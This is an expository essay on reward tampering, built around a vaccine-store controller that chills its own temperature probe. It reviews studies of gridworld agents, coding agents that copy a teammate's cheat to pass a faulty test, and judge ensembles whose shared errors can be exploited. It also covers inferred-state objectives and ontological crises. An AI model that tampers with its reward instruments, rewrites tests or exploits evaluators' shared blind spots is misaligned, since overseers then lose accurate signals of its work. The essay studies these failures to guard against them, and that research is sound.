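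One remedy is *current-reward-function optimisation*, which Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the predictions with the reward function it has now. Rewriting the function doesn't raise a plan's score, because the agent doesn't use the rewritten version to score plans.

The two versions of the remedy behave differently in the grid. In one, the agent takes into account that a later reward function will guide its later actions, so it protects the current function by avoiding the user, and it gathers rocks. In the other, the agent plans as though the current function would guide all its actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user or step on the switches. The user then corrects the program, and the agent gathers diamonds as intended.

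Neither version prevents input tampering. A vaccine controller that scores its plans with the current, unedited rule can still correctly predict that chilling the probe will give a reading of 5 °C, which the rule scores as 1. In a second grid, the agent can cover its view with fake diamonds, like taping small pictures to a camera lens. The current function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area, so a plan that ends with a view full of fakes gets the highest score.

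The guarantee against reward-function tampering assumes that the reward function takes the state as its input. A real reward function gets its information from an instrument, which the agent may still be able to tamper with even if the function is protected.

An agent that relies on its readings to make decisions may still have some reason to keep them accurate. That reason weakens when the agent and the reward function use different instruments. A vaccine controller with its own thermometer could chill the probe that sets its reward and still have all the information it needs to run the store. Everitt and colleagues derive their results from causal diagrams, which can rule out a motive for tampering but can't establish that an agent has one.

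### Failure without a strong incentive

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether limiting how much reward an agent can earn from a signal makes tampering pointless, using a reward modelled on hunger. The agent had three "needs", for new views, for picking up a key and for opening a door. Each was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and grew until the agent relieved it. The *drive* was the sum of the squared needs, and any fall in the drive earned an equal reward. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so they can't exceed 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Completing the task earned a separate reward of up to 1.

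Metoyer then gave the agent an action that set all three needs to zero, which is input tampering. In a task where agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, they succeeded in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they succeeded in all 20 runs without it and in none of 20 with it.

Africa and Ting's lemma doesn't explain this collapse, because it requires a tampering action that always gives the maximum reward, and here a second press straight after the first gives almost none. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a route that used the reset once or twice, completed the task and had a total discounted return of at least 1.462. A policy that never completes the task can't exceed 0.75, and in the first task the trained agents got about 0.7. Completing the task was therefore a far better policy, but the learning algorithm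 failed to find it.

The agents didn't learn to tamper consistently either. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and in some settings they pressed the reset less often than a random agent would. Metoyer suggests, but hasn't tested, that nearly random behaviour with a reset collects most of the available relief, and that these frequent small rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

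Charging for each press restored the task. The table shows results for the first task.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would leave most runs unsolved. The remedy also requires a way to detect every act of tampering. A program can easily count presses of a reset button, but detecting that a controller has chilled a probe may require another instrument.

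In the same setting, agents with only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, so a helpful signal became worse than no signal once the agent could reset it. The evidence comes from two small tasks and essentially one configuration of one algorithm. Metoyer didn't vary the parameter that encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal because the agents that failed kept acting randomly.

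### Finding the step that failed

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification as a reward's failure to preserve the true objective's preference ordering. This resembles measurement theory's requirement that a scale preserve the relations of an empirical structure. A designer can use the definition to identify a bad reward, but to repair it, they also need to know which step went wrong. The three possibilities below are an inference from measurement theory, not an established taxonomy.

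| What went wrong | Case | Would accurate readings have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The designers chose the wrong attribute | A boat earns reward for crossing arrows instead of completing laps | No |
| The designers combined scores without a meaningful common unit | A readability score overwhelms an accuracy score | No |
| The instrument stopped tracking the state | A bucket makes dry tomatoes look watered | Yes |

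The boat and tomato examples come from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted for language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. In the boat race, the agent earns reward whenever it enters an arrow square in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off one arrow square. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the reward, they learned to do the same. Those with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden performance score near 0.

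Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any such training, with an observed reward of 24.07 and a performance score of 48.42. Racing round the track therefore earned nearly the same reward as shuffling between two squares. The game counted every arrow correctly, so a better arrow detector would not have helped.

The meaningless combination is the one in the translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, whose model stopped writing Japanese. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) describes a failure that may be related, in which training merges different kinds of dissatisfaction into one signal, so the system can't determine why a response was penalized. For example, a rude answer and a false one might both score −1. The idea still needs empirical confirmation.

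In the tomato task, the agent should water plants but can use a bucket to make them all appear watered. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.26 and a performance score of 3.41. Çağatan and Zhao consider this gap consistent with exploiting the observations. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures. The prompts gave the models the grid and the available actions but not the goal, so the gap is not evidence that GPT-5-mini disregarded an instruction.

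The remedy depends on the type of failure. Africa and Ting argue that a reward that measures the wrong thing needs a better specification, while wireheading requires a design in which the agent can't gain control of its reward signal. Guarding the arrow detector wouldn't correct the boat's reward, and redefining a watered tomato wouldn't help while the agent could still reach the bucket.

### A broken test in a team of agents

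Current coding agents depend heavily on automated tests, which are instruments too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid forbade the agents to alter the tests or write special code for the test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

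The results below come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

| What the agent had seen | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
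| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The faulty test misjudged one program, and the resulting label then influenced agents that had not yet submitted anything. Part of the effect came from apparent permission. Among single agents, 30 of 68 cheated when told in one extra sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 given an empty record and no such sentence. The record also gave agents a working method, which may explain why many copied rejected cheats.

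A note admitting that the test was faulty reduced cheating from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so a misleading label doesn't make every capable model cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

These results show that a false reading can also spread through what agents read, without further training. They don't test the lemma about optimal policies, because the agents were released models with fixed weights and received no reward during the experiments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so it is still unknown how often such a chain starts in ordinary use.

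### Failures that fit more than one description

The faulty test is hard to place in the three-way sorting because it was wrong from the start, and no agent made it so. An agent that edits the test file tampers with the instrument, while one that writes a program to return the wrong answer the test expects changes what the test should assess. Vaid counts both as cheating.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) illustrates a different difficulty with a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, which contains four patches of dirt and a bin. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so putting a rug over dirt raises the count. The count starts at 20 and can reach 24. A robot trained on this count reached 23 by covering dirt and never took any to the bin.

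If the sensor is meant to count squares without visible dirt, it worked perfectly and the designer chose the wrong attribute. If it is meant to count clean squares, the rug stopped it from tracking them. The robot and its sensor are the same in both descriptions, so only the designer's purpose determines which is correct.

Everitt and colleagues meet the same problem when they define input tampering. When an agent holds a picture up to a camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the relation between the full state and the image hasn't changed. They can call this tampering only because they compare the image with particular features of the state that matter for the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses a simpler division, between flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints, but calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward signal and the environment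 jointly specify a task.

Learned reward models are the hardest to classify. If confidence and correctness went together in training, a reward model's scores can fit both. Suppose a language model then learns to give confident wrong answers. We could say that the reward model measured confidence all along, which would make this a case of measuring the wrong attribute. We could also say that it tracked correctness until the language model began to write answers unlike those in the training data, which would make it a failed instrument. Either way, a developer could expose the fault by testing the reward model on confident wrong answers and hesitant correct ones.

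## Can calibration and several instruments tie the number to the state?

Engineers can't compare a thermometer with temperature itself, only with other thermometers or with things whose temperature they already trust, such as melting ice. Yet *calibration* has made thermometers reliable enough to protect vaccines. It establishes how an instrument's readings depend on what it measures, which gives engineers a model for getting from an indication (the reading) to an outcome (a claim about the object).

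### From ohms to degrees

Jalloh (2024) explains in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement* that, in the simplest case, the model is a function *f* that gives the indication I for each value T of the target quantity. Engineers find *f* by measuring things with known values of T, then invert it to calculate T from later indications.

Suppose the probe in the vaccine store reports electrical resistance. A technician finds that it shows 100 ohms at 0 °C and 104 ohms at 10 °C, and that the reading rises linearly in between. The indication I, in ohms, is then related to the temperature T, in °C, by I = 100 + 0.4T. Solving for T gives T = (I − 100)/0.4, so an indication of 102 ohms means 5 °C.

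That is the temperature of the probe. An outcome about the vaccine also requires a model of the store. If the air around the probe is one degree colder than the vials, then I = 100 + 0.4(T − 1), where T is now the vaccine's temperature, and 102 ohms means the vaccine is at 6 °C. The one-degree correction is uncertain, so the outcome should include a margin of error.

Now suppose the controller chills the probe and holds it at 5 °C. The indication is then 102 ohms whatever the vaccine's temperature, so the function relating the two can't be inverted to give an outcome about the vaccine. A technician who knew about the chilling would report no result, but a reward function that still applied the old formula would record 6 °C and award the point.

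In *Calibration*, Tal (2017) describes calibration as building models of the measurement process and testing their predictions. The old formula would fail such a test after the chilling, because it predicts that the reading changes with the vaccine's temperature.

### Thermometers before temperature

Calibrating the probe required things of known temperature, and somebody had to measure those first. Isaac summarises Hasok Chang's history of how people started without any known temperatures. They began with bodily sensation, and noticed that fluids change volume roughly as things feel hotter or colder. This led to the thermoscope, which people then used to correct their sensations. For example, caves feel warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows the opposite.

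Assigning numbers to temperature required the further assumption that the fluid rises by equal amounts for equal steps of temperature. Nobody could check this without another way to measure temperature, and thermometers with different fluids gave conflicting readings.

Experimenters found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. If two thermometers of the same type give different readings in the same bath, at least one of them is wrong, whatever temperature is. The physicist Victor Regnault made such comparisons in the 1840s. Tal explains that mid-nineteenth-century scientists chose the expansion of air as their standard because of detailed experiments on how reproducible the results were with different fluids. The choice was therefore more than a convenient convention.

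Chang calls this repeated correction of concept and instrument *epistemic iteration*. It also involves theory, because a more stable standard allows more precise tests, and better theory helps people build a more stable standard.

Thermometers with the same error agree perfectly, so a test of agreement can rule out an instrument but can't show that one is accurate. Jalloh discusses a further difficulty. To treat a discrepancy between two instruments as an error, we must already assume that they measure the same thing, which Tal calls the *common quantity assumption*. Suppose an infrared thermometer aimed at the vials shows 12 °C while the chilled probe shows 5 °C. The difference counts as an error only if both are supposed to measure the vaccine's temperature.

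### Why correlation is not enough

Borsboom's definition of validity requires the attribute to cause the variation in the readings, so agreement alone isn't enough. Suppose someone connects the controller to a probe in the corridor by mistake. Hot weather warms both the corridor and the store, so for a year the corridor probe's readings predict the vaccine's temperature well. But the vaccine's temperature doesn't cause those readings. When the controller cools the store, they barely change, and the controller would have to cool the corridor to improve them.

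A state-based objective needs a causal link from the state to the reading because the agent acts on the world. Improving the state improves the reading if the state causes the reading, but it may not if the two merely share a cause.

Borsboom's condition requires the vaccine's temperature to affect the reading but allows other things to affect it too, so a probe can be valid all year and still give the controller an easier way to earn reward than controlling the temperature. The designer also needs to know that the agent's actions affect the reading only through the state, a condition Africa and Ting call "task-focused".

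Borsboom also requires that the attribute exist, which is easier to establish for temperature than for what reward models score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that some concepts, such as poverty or the quality of a PhD programme, have too many aspects for a single scale to capture without losing meaning. Helpfulness may be another such concept. If so, no single attribute exists whose variation could cause the scores, and a developer would need several measures, chosen to suit the purpose.

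### Swapping one instrument for another

If several sound instruments all track the vaccine's temperature, it shouldn't matter which one the controller uses. This suggests that a state-based objective should keep its value when one sound instrument replaces another. This criterion is an inference from a principle about measurement, and the sources for that principle do not apply it to objectives.

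The mathematician Hermann Weyl called the principle *concordance*. As van Fraassen explains in *Let's Take the Metaphysical Bull by the Horns*, Weyl required every way of determining a quantity's value in a given case to yield the same result. Van Fraassen's example is measuring how much air flows into a car engine. One type of sensor uses a heated wire and another uses a moving vane. Their signals have no obvious similarity, but a model of the gas relates both to the rate of flow, so engineers can check whether the two sensors give the same rate.

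The criterion excludes the objective "keep the resistance near 102 ohms", because a mercury thermometer has no resistance reading. Objectives must therefore refer to outcomes instead of indications. The controller that chills its probe also fails the criterion, because its reward is 1 with the probe but would be 0 with the infrared thermometer, which shows 12 °C.

The difficulty is that "sound" is ambiguous. It could mean that an instrument gives the right outcome in the situation at hand. Then the chilled probe isn't sound and the swap doesn't count, but designers would already have to know the vaccine's temperature to decide which swaps count. Or it could mean that the instrument has passed calibration. Designers can check that, but two calibrated probes on the same chilled bracket would agree, so swapping one for the other wouldn't change the reward.

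Failing the test is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the objective is state-based. Passing also doesn't show which state the instruments are measuring. Three probes hanging in the air may all give the same air temperature while the vials warm up more slowly.

### Three probes in the vaccine store

Suppose each of three probes has an error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The controller uses the average of the three. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for judges that score responses, which applies equally to probes. With *n* instruments, an error variance of σ² for each and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the average's error is

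σ²(1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is 1/3. If half of each probe's error variance comes from a draught that affects all three, ρ is 0.5 and the variance is 2/3, as it would be with 1.5 independent probes. Adding more probes in the same draught cannot reduce the variance below 0.5.

The designer might hope to detect the shared error from how much the probes disagree. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the probes' average and the root-mean-square distance between one probe and that average.

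| Situation | Typical error of the average | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.58 °C | 0.82 °C |
| Half the error variance is shared | 0.82 °C | 0.58 °C |
| The controller holds all three at 5 °C while the vaccine is at 12 °C | 7 °C | 0 °C |

The probes agree better as their average becomes less accurate. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If the true value rises by some amount and every instrument's error falls by the same amount, the readings don't change. Three readings of 5 °C are equally consistent with a vaccine at 5 °C measured by accurate probes and a vaccine at 12 °C measured by probes with a shared error of −7 °C.

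If the controller can reach only some of the three probes, whether it can fake an in-range result depends on how the readings are combined. With the vaccine at 12 °C, chilling one probe to −9 °C brings the average to 5 °C. The median stays at 12 °C until the controller chills a second probe. If the rule gives reward only when all three readings are in range, the controller has to chill all three probes.

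Requiring more readings can also make tampering less likely to succeed. In the original example, chilling a probe put its reading in range 99% of the time, and cooling the store did so 95% of the time. Suppose cooling the store still brings all the probes into range 95% of the time, but the controller has to chill each probe separately, with independent chances of failure. With three probes, chilling them works 97% of the time and is still the better choice. With six, it works 94% of the time, so the controller cools the store. But if a single stream of cold air can reach all six probes, the chance returns to 99%. The benefit therefore depends on the layout of the probes as well as their number.

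### Panels of reward models

Developers combine reward models into an *ensemble* for the same reason. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each, for every task and model size. On ordinary test data, the reward models were almost equally accurate. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 summaries, they gave their top scores to different ones more than half the time.

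Comparisons determine a model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if their constants differ. Before combining the scores, Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero, a repair in line with measurement theory.

When a single reward model chose among candidate summaries, its choice beat the original model's summary 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The rate rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained differently.

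But the ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but training against an ensemble raised the share to roughly half. Summaries became twice as long when the reward was for quality, and shorter and less specific when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves responses so far from the original data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. As an evaluator, a language model that had not seen the preference data detected more of the decline than the larger reward model, which had been trained on that data.

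Later work confirms the same weakness in more varied panels. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems with rewards from four different language models, including the one being trained. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the panel's reward kept rising. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item.

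Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels of judges on 400 pairs of responses that had trusted labels. The ten open-weight judges were five models, each used with two prompts.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
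| Six frontier judges | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The third column measures how much the judges' errors overlap. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was the most accurate, but its three members made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different companies' models didn't reduce the overlap much, since frontier judges from different providers had about the same error correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models (0.40). Eisenstein and colleagues had found that different pretraining made ensembles better, but these results show that developers have to measure whether models' errors are independent rather than assume it from the models' origins.

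Even the average correlation can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that it can fall while the majority becomes less reliable, when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges.

Giving more weight to judges that usually agree could make matters worse. Official world time is a weighted average of atomic clocks, and clocks that have tracked earlier averages well get more weight. The same rule would favour judges that make the same errors. Physicists can also model what disturbs a caesium clock and correct for it, but nobody has a comparable model of why a language model judge prefers lists.

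### Calibration under optimisation

An instrument can pass every test in one range and fail outside it. Jalloh discusses new instruments that cover a wider range than existing ones. For example, engineers can compare a new thermometer with a mercury one only above mercury's freezing point. Agreement above that temperature doesn't rule out an error that appears only below it.

Jalloh proposes an independent check, based on the rule that the terms of a physical equation must have the same dimension, so a mass can't equal a force. This can expose an instrument that measures the wrong kind of quantity. It wouldn't help with the chilled probe, because the probe's temperature and the vaccine's have the same dimension. It also wouldn't help with measuring helpfulness, because no established equations relate helpfulness to anything else.

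Optimisation also takes an instrument beyond its tested range, but it does so selectively, by favouring cases with high readings. Suppose a panel's average score has an error that averages zero over all the responses a model might write, with variance *v*. If we keep the response with the highest score out of K, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v ln K)

This assumes that very large errors are rare. When *v* is 1, the limit is 0 for a single response, 3.0 for the best of 100 and 4.3 for the best of 10,000. A panel that is calibrated on average can therefore still overrate the response it selects.

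If the agent learns from earlier scores, the limit holds only under a stronger condition. Given everything the agent has seen so far, the error on its next response must still average zero, and its spread must stay within the same bound. An agent violates this condition if it discovers that the judges overrate lists and starts writing lists.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for KL-regularised training. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out, and the trained model approaches the one that the reward models' average preferences would produce. If that average is biased, the trained model will be too. The effect of overrating a response also grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. Overrating a response by one point multiplies its probability, relative to a correctly scored response, by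 2.7 with a penalty weight of 1 and by about 22,000 with a weight of 0.1.

Specialists in measurement standards treat a calibration as valid only under certain conditions, which *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) emphasises. For a reward model, one such condition is that new responses resemble those in its test data. Training an agent against the model tends to make the agent's responses less like that data, so developers have to recalibrate on its current responses, using evidence from outside the panel.

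A little outside evidence can be enough to detect a large fault. Suppose a laboratory tests vials from five randomly chosen batches. The chance that all five are safe is 77% if the controller has been cooling the store, but only 0.2% if it has been chilling the probes.

Small faults are harder to find because the outside check has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that when we compare a panel with a single imperfect standard, we can't tell the standard's errors from an error shared by the whole panel. A second standard with independent errors lets us separate the two. Ideally, the two standards work in different ways, as an exact test and a held-out judge do.

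The laboratory tests provide this evidence only as long as the controller can't influence which vials the staff choose or what the tests show. If the results also determine its reward, it has a reason to influence them.

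## Can an objective be defined over states that the agent only infers?

Each test added to the reward is another target for tampering. An alternative is to score the vaccine's estimated condition, using the readings only as evidence of it.

Hibbard proposed this as an answer to the delusion box, with which an agent rewrites its own inputs. The agent first infers a model of its environment from the full history of its actions and readings. It then computes utility from the model's internal states:

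u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

Here h is the history, q is the learned model and z is one possible history of the model's hidden states. The agent doesn't know which z occurred, so it averages utility over the possible z's, weighted by their probability. It chooses as q the program that best explains h, with a preference for short programs. No known algorithm always finds the best program, so a real agent would have to approximate it.

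In the vaccine store, let the utility be 1 if the vaccine is safe and 0 if not, so u(h) is the probability that the vaccine is safe. Suppose the probe reads in range after cooling for 99% of safe batches and 19% of unsafe ones, and that it reads in range after chilling 99% of the time, whatever the vaccine's temperature. These figures are invented but consistent with the earlier ones.

| Action | Reading | Probability that the vaccine is safe |
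|---|---|---|
| Cool the store | In range | 0.99 |
| Cool the store | Out of range | 0.19 |
| Chill the probe | In range | 0.30 |
| Chill the probe | Out of range | 0.30 |

An in-range reading is good evidence after cooling but no evidence after chilling, so the history has to include actions. Otherwise the two readings would look the same. The expected score is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.95 for cooling and 0.30 for chilling, so the controller cools the store.

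A fixed rule that awards 0.95 for cooling and 0.30 for chilling leads to the same choice as Hibbard's formula. Their scores differ only when the controller learns something new. If it discovers that the staff have moved the vials next to the probe, so that chilling one chills the other, Hibbard's formula gives chilling a higher score, but the fixed rule still awards 0.30.

### A reason to keep the probe accurate

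Hibbard's first example has an environment with three on-off variables. The agent observes two of them and earns utility by guessing the one it can't see. It can also overwrite both observations.

If the agent doesn't overwrite its observations, they usually repeat a seven-step pattern. Two on–off variables have only four combinations, so they can't produce this pattern by themselves. The pattern also usually resumes at the right place after the agent has overwritten its observations for a few steps, so something in the environment must track the position in the pattern. The agent can therefore infer that a variable exists without ever observing it.

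At each step, the environment has a 1% chance of departing from its pattern. An agent that overwrites its observations can't notice this, so its guesses get worse. Hibbard proves that an agent with the right model will not overwrite them. In a second example, a hidden variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. An agent that watches the variable guesses correctly 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent that overwrites its observations.

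Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove the general claim. The agent's reason to keep observing also depends on uncertainty. In a deterministic environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model could predict everything and would lose nothing if it stopped observing. A vaccine store has unpredictable power cuts and doors left open, so its controller would still need a working probe.

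Everitt and colleagues also describe design principles meant to remove an agent's reason for input tampering.

### Matching the wrong variable

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function can't refer directly to a variable in that model. Hibbard proposes giving the agent a description, such as text or images, and a procedure that searches the model for a matching structure. The description may match nothing or several variables. Hibbard therefore accepts that the method won't work in every environment, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write usable descriptions.

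A wrong match is more dangerous than a missing one, because the agent keeps acting without noticing the error. Suppose the learned model has one variable for the temperature of the vials and another for the air at the probe, and the procedure matches "vaccine temperature" to the air. Then u(h) is the probability that the air at the probe is in range. This probability is 0.95 after cooling the store and 0.99 after chilling the probe, so the controller chills the probe.

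The model can be perfectly accurate in this case, and the formula works as intended. The controller also has a reason to keep its probe accurate, because it must measure the air temperature. Hibbard's result about overwriting observations therefore doesn't protect the vaccine.

Training examples could help find the right variable. *Stable Pointers to Value II* discusses model-utility learning, in which a system learns to predict the world and separately learns a classifier for the goal. The classifier takes the model's state as input, so a system that has learned what building a bridge is might reject a video of a bridge because the modelled situation contains no bridge. If the model changes, the system can relearn the classifier from the same examples.

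But the classifier has the same problem as the strawberry labels. The hypothesis that the goal is "situations that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building" always fits at least as well as the intended one, even if people add negative examples.

*Stable Pointers to Value II* suggests asking people about imaginary cases instead, such as a world where someone builds a bridge and nobody is there to label it. For the vaccine, the staff could consider a day when the vials stay cold but the log is blank. But to answer such questions about a learned model, people need an explanation of it that they can understand. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) expects future systems to learn models more complex than human mental models, which would make such explanations harder to provide.

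### The pointers problem

Designers also have models of the world. A pharmacist has to infer a vaccine's potency from dates, temperatures and test results, but wants the vaccine to be potent, not just to believe that it is. Much of what people value can only be inferred, including the happiness of people they will never meet.

An AI system meant to act on the pharmacist's values has to find what "potency" corresponds to in its own model or in the world. A biochemical model might have no variable for potency, only the amounts of several intact and damaged proteins. Alignment researchers call this the *pointers problem*. It includes defining "corresponds" as well as finding the right variables.

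Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to the state an agent infers. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, that could move between bodies but never be created. Someone who wanted to keep a certain amount of caloric in a vat wanted something that doesn't exist. Temperature or energy might be an acceptable substitute, depending on why they wanted the caloric.

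The system could avoid translation by using the person's own model, but it would then inherit the person's mistakes. If the pharmacist doesn't know that freezing ruins this vaccine, the system might freeze it.

The goals people state can already contain such mistakes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. In its simple example, confusing the two even slightly leads to behaviour that scores badly on the true reward. A reward for keeping vaccine between 2 and 8 °C has this weakness, because the range is only a means of keeping the vaccine potent.

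### Values in the way people divide possibilities

Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that people's values can't be separated from their model of the world, though we have assumed so far that they can. Before choosing, people divide an enormous range of possibilities into a few options and outcomes, which Aronowitz calls a *state space*.

One of Aronowitz's characters, Masha, has given up Jewish religious law but still plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?" If she asked "spicy or not?", she might eat something else. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly holds her old values, because they survive in the way she divides her options.

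Aronowitz argues that human state spaces have sources other than a person's current explicit values and can't be derived from those values. For example, when people watched videos and marked where a new event began, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a change of direction, in line with how the two languages describe motion. The objection that a state space merely reflects values held elsewhere does apply to a robot whose designer first decides to reward it for leaving a maze and then picks the simplest map that serves this purpose.

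This evidence shows that state spaces have independent causes, but it doesn't show that they contain values. French speakers, for example, presumably don't care more about changes of direction. Aronowitz also knows of no study testing whether abandoned values persist as Masha's do.

The dispute still affects how a system should translate someone's goals. Hamza, another of Aronowitz's characters, always chooses the option that is best for birds, but when he buys windows he compares only single and double panes. A visible coating would protect birds much better than either. On the usual view, Hamza values birds and has divided his options badly, so a helpful system should point out the coated windows. On Aronowitz's view, he is ambivalent about birds and could resolve the ambivalence by changing either his explicit values or his state space.

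The usual view seems more natural for Hamza, who may not have thought about coatings. But if Aronowitz is right about other cases, moving someone's goals into a more detailed model can change the goals. Aronowitz's argument concerns people and other agents with limited minds, so applying it to AI systems is an inference.

### When the agent changes its model

An agent may need to translate its own goals when its model of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of states or things that a model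 contains.

An agent that maximises a reward signal avoids the crisis, because its possible inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the signal is only a proxy for the changes designers want in the world.

De Blanc instead looks for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's states. Each new state s gets the utility of the old state it maps to, U(φ(s)), where U is the old utility function. If a new state maps to several old states with different probabilities, it gets the probability-weighted average of their utilities.

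The maps between the two models, one in each direction, should preserve predictions. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, we should get something close to the new model's own prediction. The models should also predict similar sensor readings for corresponding states. De Blanc measures the mismatches with KL divergence and searches for the maps that minimise the total.

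In de Blanc's test, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end to the same end of the old corridor, and matched the new middle square to each of the two old inner squares with a probability of about one half. As one would hope, the right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other square has 0.

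If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would give that square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from the uncertainty of the translation, not from any preference for standing halfway between two squares.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, requires the agent's sensors and motors to stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models.

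Applying de Blanc's criterion to the vaccine store suggests a further problem. Suppose the old model has a single temperature for the whole store and assigns a utility of 1 when it is in range. The new model gives the vaccine and the probe separate temperatures. The state "vaccine warm, probe chilled" produces in-range readings, so the part of the criterion that compares readings favours mapping it to the old state "in range", which has a utility of 1. The part that compares the effects of actions can't correct this if the vaccine's temperature never affects anything the old model predicts.

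De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how their states are labelled. The word "vaccine" in the designer's notes therefore doesn't affect the result, just as a scale's structure doesn't determine what its numbers measure.

### Variables that two models share

A translation between a person's model and an AI system's model can use features instead of whole states. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a function λ describes what happens by a list of numbers, one for each feature in a person's ontology. A second function, λ̂, does the same for another ontology, such as the system's. A *linear ontology translation* is a linear function Ψ that recovers the person's features from the other list:

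Ψ(λ̂(x)) = λ(x) for every possible course of events x

If Ψ also agrees with what each model infers from observations, there is a structure-preserving map between the two belief models. This map resembles a homomorphism in measurement theory, but it connects two descriptions of the world rather than objects and numbers.

If the person's only feature is the vaccine's temperature, and the system's features are the temperatures of the vaccine and the probe, then Ψ selects the vaccine's temperature. If the system's only feature were the probe's temperature, no translation would exist, because the vaccine could be at 5 or 12 °C when the probe is at 5 °C.

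On ordinary days, a Ψ that wrongly selects the probe's temperature gives the same number as a correct one. The condition also excludes this Ψ, but only because it covers every course of events, including those in which the controller chills the probe.

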